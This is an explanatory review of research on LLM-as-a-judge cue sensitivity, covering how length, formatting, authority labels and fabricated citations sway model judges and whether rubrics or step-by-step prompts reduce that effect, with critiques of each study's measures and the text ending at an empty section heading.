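# Does Structured Reasoning Make Language Models Harder to Sway? Rubrics, Step-by-Step Prompts and Superficial Cues

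## What does it mean for a model to be swayed by a cue, and how is it measured?

Developers can use a large language model to grade text by giving it a question and one or more answers, then asking for a score or for the better of two answers. A model in this role is called a *judge*, and the practice is called "LLM-as-a-judge". Judges are cheaper and faster than human graders, but their verdicts are also affected by things that aren't evidence of quality, such as an answer's length, its formatting or a claim that an expert wrote it. Developers often try to keep the judge focused on substance by telling it to reason step by step or work through a list of criteria. Tests of these methods have had mixed results, and interpreting those results requires attention to what each experiment measured.

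Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) illustrate the basic design with a small test in *The Silent Judge*. They took 100 questions from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations from the forum Reddit, paired two human answers to each, and asked OpenAI's GPT-4o which answer was better overall. Below the answers they added one line for each, attributing the first to a human expert in the field and the second to an unknown source. GPT-4o picked the first answer 62% of the time. When they swapped the labels and changed nothing else, it picked the first answer 44% of the time. Any difference in quality between the answers was the same in both runs, and the model's randomness was turned off, so the 18-point gap can hardly come from anything except the labels.

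A *cue* is a feature shown to the model that, in the experiment, carries no information about which answer is right or better. *Cue sensitivity* is how much the model's verdict changes when only the cue changes.

### Where judges work, and what they return

Soumik notes in *Judging the Judges* (2026) that public benchmarks that rank chat models, such as MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, rely on judges. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) notes that judges are also used in training, where their verdicts serve as the reward. If a judge rates long answers more highly, the model being trained can learn to write them. Companies also use judges to monitor the quality of live products. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), which concerns an AI dental hygiene coach, describes health settings where models score responses against expert-written criteria.

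The judge usually gives its verdict in one of two ways. In *pairwise comparison*, it picks the better of two answers, sometimes with a tie allowed. In *pointwise scoring*, it gives a single answer a number; a sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) asks for a rating from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. According to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), pairwise comparison is central to collecting preferences, while scoring matters when an absolute grade is needed, as in marking a student's proof. Ye and colleagues regard scoring without a reference answer as less reliable than pairwise comparison, because context easily changes the score, and they ran most of their tests on pairs. The order of the answers can affect the choice in a pairwise comparison, so careful experimenters randomise the order or run each pair both ways round.

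### Cues in the text and cues attached to it

Some cues are part of the answer itself, such as fluent prose, length, headings and bullet points, a confident tone, and citations. Ye and colleagues had a model invent a book reference and insert it into an answer. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) padded summaries with redundant text and, in a separate test, rewrote summaries to sound more assertive while keeping the facts.

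Other cues are added to the answer from outside, such as an author label, an endorsement or someone else's earlier verdict. Ye and colleagues told judges that 90% of people thought one answer was better and, as a pure distraction, that the author of one answer loved eating pasta. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) attached labels for source, date of writing, and the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education.

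The difference matters in practice because a developer who knows about an author label can delete it before the judge reads anything, whereas removing a confident tone requires rewriting the answer.

### When the same feature is real evidence

Experts are often right, so a reader who cannot otherwise check a medical answer does well to ask who wrote it, and a model that gives some weight to an expert's name is not obviously making a mistake. In *The Silent Judge*, the label was uninformative only because the experimenters assigned it without regard to who had written what, and GPT-4o could not have detected this. The 18 points therefore show that the model's verdict depends on a line anyone could type, but not that its reasoning was bad.

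Ten independent reports of an event are better evidence than one, but ten reprints of the same wire story are no better than a single copy. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), judges read reports from invented outlets and decided whether a claim was true. Identical copies of a single report moved them from "Unsure" to "True".

Length is harder to sort out, because a longer answer may well be more complete. Soumik built two sets of pairs to pull the explanations apart. In one he took thorough answers averaging 485 words and cut them to about 182, so that the longer version really was better. All five of his judges preferred the complete version, in 88% to 100% of cases. But a judge that merely counted words would have done just as well. In the other set a model expanded answers of about 64 words to about 178 without adding facts, and there the right verdict is a tie. A judge that picks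 the expanded version anyway is responding to length, or at least to filler. (Soumik concedes that the quality of the filler may matter too, since one model wrote all of it.)

Experimenters have two ways out. They can hold the content fixed, or they can use questions where they know the right answer. Tapwal and colleagues found out why one of these is necessary. Their judges often preferred summaries by language models to summaries from older programs that lift sentences from the source, and much of that preference reflected better summaries. To isolate the labels, they had one model write two paraphrases with the same meaning and then changed only what the label said about each. They call a judge *cue-invariant* when

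P(r | X, C) = P(r | X),

where r is the verdict, X the texts and C the cue. In words, once the texts are given, the cue makes no difference to the chance of any verdict. The comparison point is the *blind condition*, in which the judge receives the same texts with no cue at all.

### Five kinds of structure

A *step-by-step prompt*, also called a chain-of-thought prompt, tells the model to write out its reasoning before giving its verdict or answer. A *rubric* is a list of criteria for judging an answer, sometimes with scales and weights. Researchers use both terms loosely, and "structured reasoning" can refer to any of the following.

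| Structure | What the prompt asks for before the verdict | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Free step-by-step reasoning | An analysis, on whatever points the judge chooses | Which points count, and how much |
| Criteria merely named | Attention to a short list, such as accuracy and fluency | Whether and how the judge applies the list |
| A score for each criterion | A number per criterion | What each number rests on |
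| A yes/no checklist | An answer to each of several narrow questions | How to read each question |
| Evidence recorded before scoring | Notes with quotations, then scores from the notes alone | Which passages to quote |

Soumik's rubric prompt asks the judge to score each answer from 1 to 5 on accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and reasoning depth. The judge gives its verdict in a separate field, so it can score one answer higher and still choose the other. A stricter method computes the verdict from the scores. It multiplies each criterion's score by its weight, adds the results to get each answer's total, Σ w·s, and picks the answer with the higher total.

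Tapwal and colleagues describe this stricter arrangement in their method section as "structured chain-of-thought". However, the prompt they print only tells the judge to evaluate along accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, then give an overall verdict with a short explanation. If they ran that prompt, their results for it are about naming criteria and provide little evidence about scoring each one. Both versions are *criteria-guided prompts*, meaning prompts that tell the judge to evaluate along named criteria before it decides, but pooling them would be a mistake.

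Checklists break the judgement up further. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) credits one such method, CheckEval, with raising agreement, which is not the same as lowering cue sensitivity.

The last row of the table is an *evidence-first procedure*. In Tapwal and colleagues' version, called Proof-Before-Preference, the judge first writes notes on each criterion and quotes the passages that support them, but may not yet give a verdict. The notes are then final, and the judge uses only them to assign scores from 0 to 5, which determine the ranking. In the printed prompt, the labels are visible while the judge collects quotations, so a cue could still affect which passages it picks.

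Developers also combine these structures. Soumik's most elaborate single-judge setup uses a prompt that requests both criterion scores and step-by-step reasoning. It runs the prompt twice, with the answers in opposite order, and records a tie when the two runs disagree.

### Flips, signed scores and misleading pairs

The *flip rate* is the share of items on which the verdict changes when only the cue changes. Ye and colleagues report its complement, the robustness rate, where 0.80 means that 20% of verdicts flipped. They also ran each comparison twice with no cue added to measure the noise floor, because a judge whose output is partly random will sometimes contradict itself. When they added a fake citation, GPT-4-Turbo changed its verdict on 15.4% of pairs, but it also did so on 14.4% of unaltered pairs from the same dataset, so most of those changes could be noise. For ChatGPT the two figures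 were 33.8% and 9.4%, which shows that the citation clearly had an effect.

A flip rate has no direction. To find out whether the judge leans towards the cue, researchers use a *signed bias score*. Soumik defines it on pairs with equal content as

b = P(judge prefers the cued answer) − P(judge prefers the other answer).

The score b runs from −1 to +1. Suppose a judge receives 100 such pairs, favours the cued answer in 60 and the other answer in 25, and calls the remaining 15 ties. Then b = 0.60 − 0.25 = +0.35. Ties count only towards the total. A judge that favoured the cued answer 35 times and called 65 ties would also score +0.35, but it would be right far more often, because a tie is the correct verdict on every pair. The number of ties should therefore be reported with the score.

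The number of pairs also affects how precise the score is. If each verdict counts as +1, 0 or −1, the variance in the 60–25–15 example is 0.85 − 0.35², or about 0.73. With 100 pairs, the standard error is about 0.085 and the 95% margin is roughly ±0.17. With 50 pairs, the margin grows to about ±0.24. Many published bias scores come from sets of about that size.

Both papers led by Marioriyad define a "verdict shift rate" as the share of verdicts that flip when the labels are swapped, but their tables report the signed difference between two selection rates, in which opposite flips cancel out. The 18 points for the expert label could mean that 18 of 100 verdicts flipped, all towards the expert, or that 30 flipped towards the expert and 12 away, a flip rate of 42%. Similarly, the 2-point shift that Marioriyad and colleagues report for GPT-4o and gender labels is evidence against a consistent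 lean, but it doesn't rule out flips in both directions.

The third common measure is *accuracy on misleading pairs*, where one answer is better but the other looks better. LLMBar, a public test set of 419 pairs, contains many such pairs, and Soumik used 200 of them. Picking at random would score 50%. This measure is the closest to what developers care about, because every error is a wrong verdict. However, a judge can pick the worse answer either because its surface was misleading or because the judge didn't understand the question, and accuracy alone doesn't distinguish the two. Researchers can separate them by running the same pairs with and without the cue, which also lets them count harmful flips (right to wrong) separately from helpful ones.

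### Agreement with people is a different quantity

Most studies of judges report none of these figures. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes the usual measure as alignment with human annotators or with a stronger model, expressed as a plain agreement rate, a rank correlation, or Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance. A prompt can improve all of these without changing cue sensitivity.

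For example, suppose a judge is tested on 100 ordinary pairs. In 80 of them one answer is plainly better, and in the other 20 the answers are about equal and the human raters split evenly. Under its old prompt, the judge gets 60 of the 80 right. In the close pairs it always picks the answer with more formatting, which matches the raters 10 times, so agreement is 70%. A new prompt raises the 60 to 72 but doesn't change the judge's preference for formatting, and agreement rises to 82%. On equal-content pairs, the judge's signed score for formatting would be +1 under either prompt. Agreement can mask this preference even more in real data, because good answers are often also well formatted and the raters may like formatting themselves. In both cases, following the cue raises agreement.

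Something like this happened in Soumik's experiments, which he ran between April and June 2025. With the combined setup, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 went from 58.0% to 69.5% agreement with human labels on 400 MT-Bench pairs. Its signed score for preferring markdown (headings, bullets, bold type) over plain prose with the same content went from +0.68 to +0.73. Meta's Llama 3.3-70B rose from 65.0% to 69.5% agreement, while its score for preferring padded answers went from +0.44 to +0.56 and its markdown score went from +0.40 to +0.35. These bias scores come from 50 padded pairs and 50 formatting pairs, with each formatting pair shown in both orders, so the changes in them are too small to treat as real. Claude's gain in agreement is well outside chance, but its markdown score did not drop.

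A judge can also be unaffected by cues and still agree poorly with human labels. If it answered "tie" to everything, its flip rate and bias score would both be zero, but it would agree with the human labels on only 97 of those 400 pairs.

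## How strongly do polish and claimed authority move a model given no structure?

To tell whether a rubric protects a judge, a developer first needs to know how far cues move the same judge without one. Few studies provide a clean baseline. Many have every judge write an explanation before it decides, so their "plain" runs already include some free-form reasoning. Others test models that answer questions instead of grading answers.

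Early studies tested many cues on many judges. In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) had models compare one another's answers to 50 questions, using a plain prompt that asked which answer was more coherent. Their benchmark, CoBBLEr, covers 16 judges, most of which saw 5,250 pairs, each in both orders. In *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?*, Chen and colleagues (2024) added fabricated citations to answers and, according to Ye and colleagues, found that these could disrupt a judge's accuracy. Ye and colleagues reused that test in their own study of 12 biases in six leading models of 2024. The sample verdicts they print begin with an explanation, so their results are not a baseline for judging without reasoning.

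### Length, tone and presentation

In CoBBLEr, OpenAI's InstructGPT and ChatGPT preferred the longer answer in 66% and 63% of pairs, and GPT-4 in 56%, where 50% would mean no preference. However, the longer answers may have been better. When Koo and colleagues split the results by which models wrote the answers, GPT-4 preferred the longer answer 71% of the time for large models' answers but 46% of the time for small models' answers, which a simple preference for length wouldn't explain. They reply that all the answers were about equally close in meaning to reference answers, but they used a coarse automatic measure to check this.

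Ye and colleagues controlled content better. They took pairs of answers to mathematics and science questions, in which one answer was clearly better, and had GPT-4-Turbo pad the worse one. The share of verdicts that changed ranged from 2.3% for GPT-4o to 11.6% for Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, compared with at most 3% when they reran the unaltered pairs. Padding had only a modest effect when the answers clearly differed in quality.

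Tone had a much larger effect. When GPT-4-Turbo rewrote the better answer to sound sad, angry or fearful, five of the six judges kept their original verdict in only 24% to 38% of pairs. When it rewrote the worse answer instead, more than 90% of verdicts stayed the same, so the judges were penalizing emotional language. It is debatable whether this counts as bias. In the paper's example, the angry version tells a reader who asked about dictionary order that it's "not rocket science", and a judge asked about helpfulness has some reason to mark that down.

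Neither catalogue includes a test of headings, bullets or bold type, though Chen and colleagues did include "beauty bias", a preference for attractive presentation. Soumik later scored Claude Sonnet 4's preference for markdown at +0.68 under an ordinary prompt, which gives a sense of how strong that preference can be.

Code allows a stricter test of presentation, because a program either works or doesn't. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, collected 200 beginner-contest problems in each of five programming languages, with one correct and one incorrect human-written solution to each. They then made only changes that don't affect how the programs run. Adding eight functions that are never called raised the share of correct Python programs that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted from 79.7% to 89.3%, and the share of incorrect ones it accepted from 36.5% to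 53.4%. Adding a single unused function had no consistent effect across the models used as judges.

Replacing meaningful variable names with random 24-letter strings also made Gemini more lenient, and it then accepted 48.2% of the incorrect programs. Most people would find that code harder to read, so a human taste for polish doesn't fully explain the effect. Moon and colleagues suggest that models associate long names with sophistication, but don't test this. All their judges were prompted to reason step by step, so free reasoning didn't prevent these effects.

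### Invented majorities and invented references

Koo and colleagues also told judges that, for example, 85% of people believed one answer was better. Ten of the 16 models went along with the claim in more than 70% of cases, compared with 47% for human raters. The paper puts chance at 25%, which is what a judge choosing at random would score if a choice counts only when the judge repeats it with the answers swapped. A judge that ignored the claim and chose consistently would score nearer 50%, assuming the claim favoured the better answer half the time.

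GPT-4 never chose the answer the claim favoured. CoBBLEr treats zero as the best possible score, but a judge that ignored the claim would sometimes have agreed with it by chance. GPT-4 may have been reacting against the claim, which is also a way of being influenced by it.

The size of the supposed majority seems to matter little. In tests by Ye and colleagues, GPT-4o kept its verdict in 77.3% of pairs when the prompt mentioned a 60% majority and in 80.0% when it mentioned a 90% majority. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept its verdict in 56.3% and 62.7% of pairs, respectively.

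For the citation test, Ye's team invented quotations from famous people, book references and web addresses. Web addresses changed the fewest verdicts for all six judges. GPT-4o changed its verdict on 25.3% of pairs with a quotation, 20.0% with a book and 18.7% with a web address, against 7.5% when the prompt stayed the same. The figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet were 14.4%, 14.4% and 11.6%, against 8.5%. Each of these figures comes from about 150 pairs and has a margin of error of at least five points, so Claude's 3.1-point rise with web addresses could be noise.

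These pairs came from collections of user preferences, where the two answers are often close in quality, whereas the padding test used pairs with a clear winner. Ye's team think this difference explains why biases looked stronger on the preference pairs. Because of it, we also can't tell from their figures whether a fake citation is a stronger cue than padding.

### Does a higher rank carry more weight?

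In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) varied the credibility of an endorsement while keeping its wording the same. They tested 11 open models of up to 32 billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice questions rather than judging answers. The questions came from four datasets: AQuA-RAT (algebra), LEXam (law exams), and MedQA and MedMCQA (medical exams).

Each question appeared in nine prompts. One had no endorsement. In four, a person of a given rank endorsed the correct option in a single line under the question, and in the other four the same people endorsed an incorrect option. The endorsers gave no reasons, and their ranks ran from high-school student to professor for algebra, from undergraduate law student to senior legal counsel for law, and from first-year medical student to board-certified physician for medicine.

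The clearest case is DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B on MedQA. This small *reasoning model* (one trained to reason at length before it answers) had an accuracy of 0.543 without an endorsement.

| Who endorses an option | Change in accuracy when the option is right | Change in accuracy when it is wrong | Answers unchanged when it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −0.127 | −0.019 | 80.0% |
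| Third-year medical student | −0.049 | −0.033 | 79.7% |
| Chief medical resident | +0.116 | −0.093 | 75.8% |
| Board-certified physician | +0.381 | −0.356 | 38.6% |

Accuracy rose to 0.924 when the physician supported the right option and fell to 0.187 when the physician supported a wrong one, below the 0.25 expected from guessing among four options. Most of the loss comes between the resident and the physician, although Mammen and colleagues describe a steady gradient. Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning shows the same pattern. Its accuracy started at 0.695 and fell by 0.097 when the resident supported a wrong option and by 0.379 when the physician did.

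In the first row of the table, accuracy fell by almost 13 points when a first-year student endorsed the right answer, although the paper's text describes this change as near zero. Two of Google's Gemma models also lost eight or nine points in that condition. The models seem to treat a beginner's support as a reason to choose a different answer, so the label still affects their answers.

On the law questions, Gemma-3-12B came close to copying the senior counsel's answers. Its accuracy started at 0.46, rose to 0.982 when the counsel was right and fell to 0.063 when the counsel was wrong. The effect followed rank less closely here, since a third-year law student's mistake lowered the model's accuracy more than a law clerk's did.

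Whether deferring to an expert pays depends on how often the expert is right. Let p be the chance that the physician is right. The expected change in DeepSeek's MedQA accuracy is then

0.381p − 0.356(1 − p),

which is positive whenever p is above about 0.48. A real physician who answered most exam questions correctly would help this model on average. The danger comes from endorsements that somebody has made up, or from experts who are wrong on exactly the questions where the model would have been right.

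The paper also claims that reasoning models remain susceptible despite their extended reasoning, but the experiment doesn't test that. Mammen's team generated no text. They took the option letter that the model rated most probable as its next output and counted it as the answer, so DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B did none of the reasoning it was trained to do. The result is a good unstructured baseline because it shows how strongly an endorsement affects the model's immediate answer, but it is poor evidence about reasoning. It also doesn't show a model abandoning an answer it had already given in conversation, because every prompt was a separate run.

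Reading answers this way causes trouble on AQuA-RAT, where solving a problem usually takes several lines of algebra. Baseline accuracy there ranged from 0.181 to 0.362, and guessing among the five options would give 0.20. Qwen-2.5-14B's accuracy rose from its 0.295 baseline by 0.114 when a professor endorsed a wrong answer and by 0.185 when a high-school student did. A wrong hint can't have improved its algebra, but the extra line may have shifted its probabilities across the answer letters. If so, comparisons with the baseline mix that effect with deference. Comparisons between ranks are safer because every endorsed prompt had the extra line, and Qwen's gain shrank as the misleading endorser's rank rose. Even so, the models that started well above chance deserve more weight.

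Another experiment links claimed authority with polish. The researchers wrote correct answers in the style of a professor and of a high-school student, with no labels, and recorded the model's internal activations for each. They then subtracted the average difference in activations between the two styles while the model answered questions in which a physician endorsed a wrong answer. On MedMCQA, accuracy moved back towards the baseline. This suggests that an expert manner and an expert title partly share an internal representation, although the sample answers also differ in precision. The experiment tested only wrong endorsements, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a model would lose when the expert is right.

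### Citations beside true and false claims

Unlike a title, which identifies who holds an opinion, a citation implies that published evidence exists. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, RN and Kumar, 2026) tested whether adding a citation affects a model's accuracy. Its benchmark, AuthorityBench, has 220,564 prompts covering claims from general knowledge, science, law and medicine. It pairs both true and false claims with both real and fabricated citations, and also presents each claim without a citation.

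They measure the "hallucination rate", the share of a model's responses that another model, Qwen3-8B, marks as false when given the correct answer. Two researchers checked 1,500 of these marks, and the paper reports a kappa of 0.83. When the claim is true, a hallucination will usually mean the model denied it.

Adding fabricated citations to true claims raised the error rate in all seven models. Among the models tested on a balanced subset of about 15,000 prompts, the rate rose from 17.6% to 37.3% for OpenAI's GPT 5.4 mini, from 32.1% to 47.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 12.5% to 22.7% for Gemma 4 31B and from 13.0% to 16.3% for DeepSeek V3.2. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had the largest increase, about 22 points. Real citations also raised errors on true claims in six of the seven models, by up to 15.6 points (GPT 5.4 mini).

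A model that trusted a fabricated citation would be more likely to accept the true claim beside it, so the added errors on true claims don't fit what Khurana and colleagues call deference to authority. On false claims, fabricated citations reduced errors for Llama, Claude Haiku and GPT 5.4 mini, by 6.5 points for Claude and 13.9 for Llama. The simplest reading of both results is that these three models became more likely to reject any claim with a citation, which raised errors on true claims and lowered them on false ones. In the two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini, fabricated citations raised errors on false claims as well, by up to 4.6 points, which does look like misplaced trust.

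Some of the errors on true claims may have another explanation. The grader gives the whole response one yes-or-no mark, so a response that accepts the fact but says something wrong about the source could count as a hallucination. Distinguishing errors about the claim from errors about the source would require marking each separately.

The effect depends heavily on the subject. For true general-knowledge claims with fabricated citations, error rates ranged from 35% to about 78%, with Llama at 77.9%, Claude Haiku at 77.4% and GPT 5.4 mini at 68.9%. Models were swayed least on legal claims, where many of the changes were not statistically significant. Medical results depended on how much room each model had to get worse. In science, citations appeared to reduce errors in some models, which the paper attributes to their high starting error rates.

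The general-knowledge claims came from Wikipedia and had no academic references, so the team gave them "real" citations from the science, medical and legal collections. Comparing real with fabricated sources therefore means little in that domain. Using citations from another field can itself change the error rate considerably. DeepSeek V3.2 made errors on 7.0% of legal claims with legal citations and on 35.7% with citations from other fields.

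The paper also says that every model did worst on true claims with a fabricated citation, but its own figures contradict this for two models. Gemma 3 4B made errors on 24.1% of these prompts and on 42.2% of false claims with no citation. DeepSeek V3.2 made errors on 16.3% and 19.4%, respectively.

Prestige made almost no difference. The team sorted 480 journals and other venues into four tiers, and the highest and lowest error rates among the tiers differed by 0.5 to 3.7 points. Error rates did not rise or fall steadily with prestige in any model. The region suggested by an author's surname also had little effect. The placement of the citation mattered more, with error rates differing by 4 to 17 points between formats. Opening with "According to" and the source was one of the two riskiest formats in five of the seven models, while giving only a name and year was the safest in six.

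A physician's endorsement sways a model much more than a medical student's, yet a leading journal sways it no more than an obscure one. This may be because Mammen's labels state the endorser's rank outright, whereas a model has to know a journal's standing to react to it. The endorsements also point to a particular option, so a model can follow them without assessing any claim.

### Labels for the author and labels for the answer

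An expert endorsement combines a person's standing with a claim that the answer is right. Moon and colleagues separated the two in their code experiments by adding a comment at the top of a program saying that an expert had written it, that a beginner had written it, or simply that it was "correct code".

Their paper opens with an example in which the expert comment leads a judge to accept a broken program, but the average effect was small. With the comment, GPT-4o accepted 0.8 to 4.3 percentage points more of the incorrect programs across C++, Python, Java and JavaScript. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no consistent shift and accepted slightly fewer of the correct programs in three of the four languages. These effects are much smaller than the 18-point shift that an expert label produced in GPT-4o's choices between forum answers. One plausible reason is that a judge can check code against its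 task, while two plain-language explanations may be hard to tell apart.

The beginner comment did more harm. It lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's acceptance of correct programs by 9.0 to 18.8 points and GPT-4o's by 4.2 to 6.4.

In the main results, the words "correct code" alone affected all four judges more than the expert comment did. When they were added, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B accepted 83.3% of correct Python programs, up from 49.0%, and 41.9% of incorrect ones, up from 16.5%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's acceptance of incorrect programs rose by 15 to 19 percentage points. GPT-4o's largest fall in accuracy, 26.7 points on correct Java programs, came from comments that misdescribed the program's purpose, not from claims of expertise.

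Moon's team also had Gemini 2.0 Flash write test cases before it judged the Python programs. The "correct code" comment still raised its acceptance of correct programs by 8.1 points, compared with 8.4 under the original prompt. For incorrect programs, the increase shrank from 11.7 points to 6.7. Average accuracy on programs with no added comment fell from 71.6% to 66.8%.

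## Does telling a judge to reason step by step make it harder to sway?

The judges in Moon and colleagues' code experiments reasoned step by step, and cues still swayed them. But reasoning could reduce a cue's effect without removing it. Testing this requires giving the same judge the same answers with and without the instruction to reason.

### An early test on misleading pairs

Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) made this comparison in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, which introduced LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer follows an instruction and the other doesn't. The team took 100 ordinary pairs from existing preference data and edited them until one answer was objectively better. In the other 319, the worse answer tends to look better.

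Most of the misleading answers respond well to a slightly different instruction. For 134 pairs, the team found a similar instruction in the same dataset and paired its polished answer with a weaker model's answer to the original instruction. One instruction asks for the surface area of a cube with side 4. The correct answer is just "96", while the misleading answer fluently explains how to calculate the surface area of any cube but never gives the number. GPT-4 wrote the similar instruction for 92 more pairs. It also wrote 47 answers meant to look right but be useless, and the team wrote the last 46 pairs by hand.

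Four judges based on ChatGPT then saw every candidate pair in both orders, and the team discarded a pair if most of the eight verdicts were right. This process deliberately kept pairs that are hard for ChatGPT, so its accuracy of about one third is expected. The pairs are not hard for people, as two of the researchers independently chose the same answer in 57 of 60 sampled misleading pairs.

The plain prompt allowed only a verdict, so it serves as a baseline without written reasoning. The step-by-step prompt asked for a brief explanation first. Another prompt added three rules: consider first whether the answer does what the instruction asks, treat anything more or less than that as a fault, and ignore the order of the answers. The team also had the judge write up to three questions about the specific instruction (for example, whether an answer gives exactly three tips) or write its own answer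 for comparison. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored as follows.

| Prompt for GPT-4 | Accuracy on misleading pairs |
|---|---|
| Plain | 73.1% |
| Rules | 80.8% |
| Rules and step-by-step reasoning | 76.6% |
| Rules and self-written questions | 82.0% |
| Rules and the judge's own answer | 82.6% |
| Rules, questions and own answer | 82.8% |

GPT-4 scored 80.8% with the rules alone and 76.6% when the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning, a drop of about four points, or a net loss of roughly a dozen pairs. The 76.6% is still higher than the 73.1% it scored with neither, but that gain can't be credited to reasoning because the step-by-step prompt also included the rules.

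Google's PaLM 2 lost ten points in the same comparison, from 65.2% to 55.1%. It gave the same verdict in both orders on only 39.6% of the misleading pairs, down from 72.1%, so after reasoning it often chose by position. Llama 2 and ChatGPT gained two or three points on the misleading pairs but lost five or more on the ordinary ones.

Zeng and colleagues observe that the written reasoning often favoured the superficially better answer even more. They don't count how often, and they asked for only a brief explanation, so this is limited evidence about longer reasoning. Their extra tests suggest when reasoning helps. On pairs about two-digit addition, it raised GPT-4's accuracy from 63.9% to 84.3%, presumably because writing out the sum shows which answer is correct. On the same kind of problem in base 9, accuracy rose only from 21.3% to 22.2%, well below the 50% that guessing would give. Where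 the instruction asked for an unhelpful answer, reasoning lowered PaLM 2's accuracy from 80.5% to 51.7%. Its explanations often took no account of that request and gave careful reasons for choosing the helpful answer.

### Four prompts on the same judges

In 2025, Soumik tested reasoning and criteria separately on newer models. He gave five judges a plain prompt, his five-criterion rubric, a step-by-step prompt and the merged prompt from his combined setup, which runs each pair in both orders and counts a disagreement as a tie. He also ran the plain prompt in both orders for a fair comparison with the merged prompt. The table shows percentage accuracy on his 200 LLMBar pairs.

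| Judge | Plain | Rubric | Step by step | Plain, both orders | Merged, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.0 | 74.0 | 87.0 | 70.0 | 78.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.5 | 84.0 | 83.5 | 76.0 | 76.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.0 | 82.0 | 83.0 | 78.5 | 81.0 |
| GPT-4o | 73.4 | 71.9 | 76.4 | 62.3 | 65.3 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 66.5 | 58.5 | 70.5 | 60.0 | 53.5 |

Only Claude's 13-point gain from step-by-step reasoning is clearly larger than chance would produce. GPT-4o, Gemini Flash and Llama gained three or four points, which could be noise with 200 pairs, and Gemini Pro gained nothing. The rubric changed the accuracy of four judges by two points or less and lowered Llama's by eight. Llama's drop is significant on its own but not after correcting for the 20 comparisons in the table.

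Running the merged prompt in both orders explains much of why it seems to do worse than reasoning alone for every judge. Every LLMBar pair has a winner, so a tie is always wrong. A second run can lower a judge's score by turning right verdicts into ties, but it can't raise it. Compared with the plain prompt, also run in both orders, the merged prompt scored eight points higher for Claude, between half a point and three points higher for GPT-4o and the two Gemini models, and 6.5 points lower for Llama. So Llama did worse with the rubric whether or not it also had to reason.

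Soumik's experiment doesn't directly replicate the 2023 one. He describes all of LLMBar as adversarial, although 100 of its pairs are ordinary. If he drew his 200 pairs at random, about 48 of them were ordinary. His plain prompt also asked for reasoning with the verdict, so he compared a demand for explicit steps with a looser request for reasons, rather than with a request for a verdict alone. That makes a null result like Gemini Pro's hard to interpret.

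### Does reasoning reduce the pull of formatting and length?

A judge can fail on LLMBar because it misread the instruction, so pairs with equal content test cue sensitivity more directly. Every judge saw Soumik's 50 formatting pairs in both orders. Under the plain prompt, the signed scores for preferring markdown were +0.76 for Gemini Pro, +0.72 for Gemini Flash, +0.68 for Claude, +0.40 for Llama and +0.10 for GPT-4o. When both answers were identical, no judge's score for preferring one position exceeded 0.04 in either direction. Style bias was therefore a much larger problem than position bias.

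A preference for markdown may not be a mistake, since headings and lists can make an answer easier to use. To check, Soumik and one volunteer chose between the two versions in each of 30 pairs and picked markdown 57% of the time. On the same pairs, Gemini Pro picked it 97% of the time, Claude 83% and GPT-4o 53%. Two readers, one of whom designed the experiment, are weak evidence of what people prefer, but Gemini Pro's figure would be far from theirs even with a wide margin of error.

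The preference for markdown also depends on the subject. Claude always preferred markdown for mathematics and factual questions but had no preference for creative writing, where GPT-4o leaned towards prose with a score of −0.45. Soumik accepts that markdown may have a real advantage in technical answers, which would make part of the measured bias reasonable.

The step-by-step prompt lowered Claude's markdown score from +0.68 to +0.49 and Gemini Pro's from +0.76 to +0.60. With the merged prompt they scored +0.73 and +0.74, so adding the rubric seems to have undone most of the benefit. But the sample is small. If the 100 showings were independent, the margin of error on a change between two prompts would be about ±0.2, so neither drop alone is strong evidence of an effect. Both prompts were tested on the same pairs, which should make the comparison somewhat more precise.

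A lower score also doesn't necessarily mean more correct verdicts. On the 30 pairs that people also read, Claude never called a tie with the plain prompt, although a tie was always the right answer. If it still avoided ties while reasoning step by step, the drop to +0.49 means it switched about 10% of its verdicts from markdown to prose, and those verdicts were still wrong. The switch would help with ranking models, because errors in both directions partly cancel out, whereas a consistent lean towards markdown favours whichever model uses it more.

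Reasoning step by step did not make judges harder to sway with length. The next table gives signed scores for how strongly judges preferred padded answers to shorter ones with the same facts.

| Judge | Plain | Step by step | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
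| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |

When the judge reasoned, four of the five scores moved towards the longer answer and the fifth did not change. Claude went from slightly preferring the shorter answer to preferring the longer one even more slightly, so it was no more biased than before. GPT-4o changed most, from nearly neutral to a noticeable preference for padding. With only 50 pairs, no single change is reliable, but the overall pattern does not support the idea that reasoning makes judges discount filler. Soumik suggests that the more elaborate prompts may lead judges to see the longer answer as more thorough.

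He calls step-by-step reasoning "universally positive" and recommends it as the default for judges he didn't test. That is true of average agreement with human labels on MT-Bench, which improved at least slightly for all five judges, but not of resistance to padding.

### Agreement with people favours a different prompt

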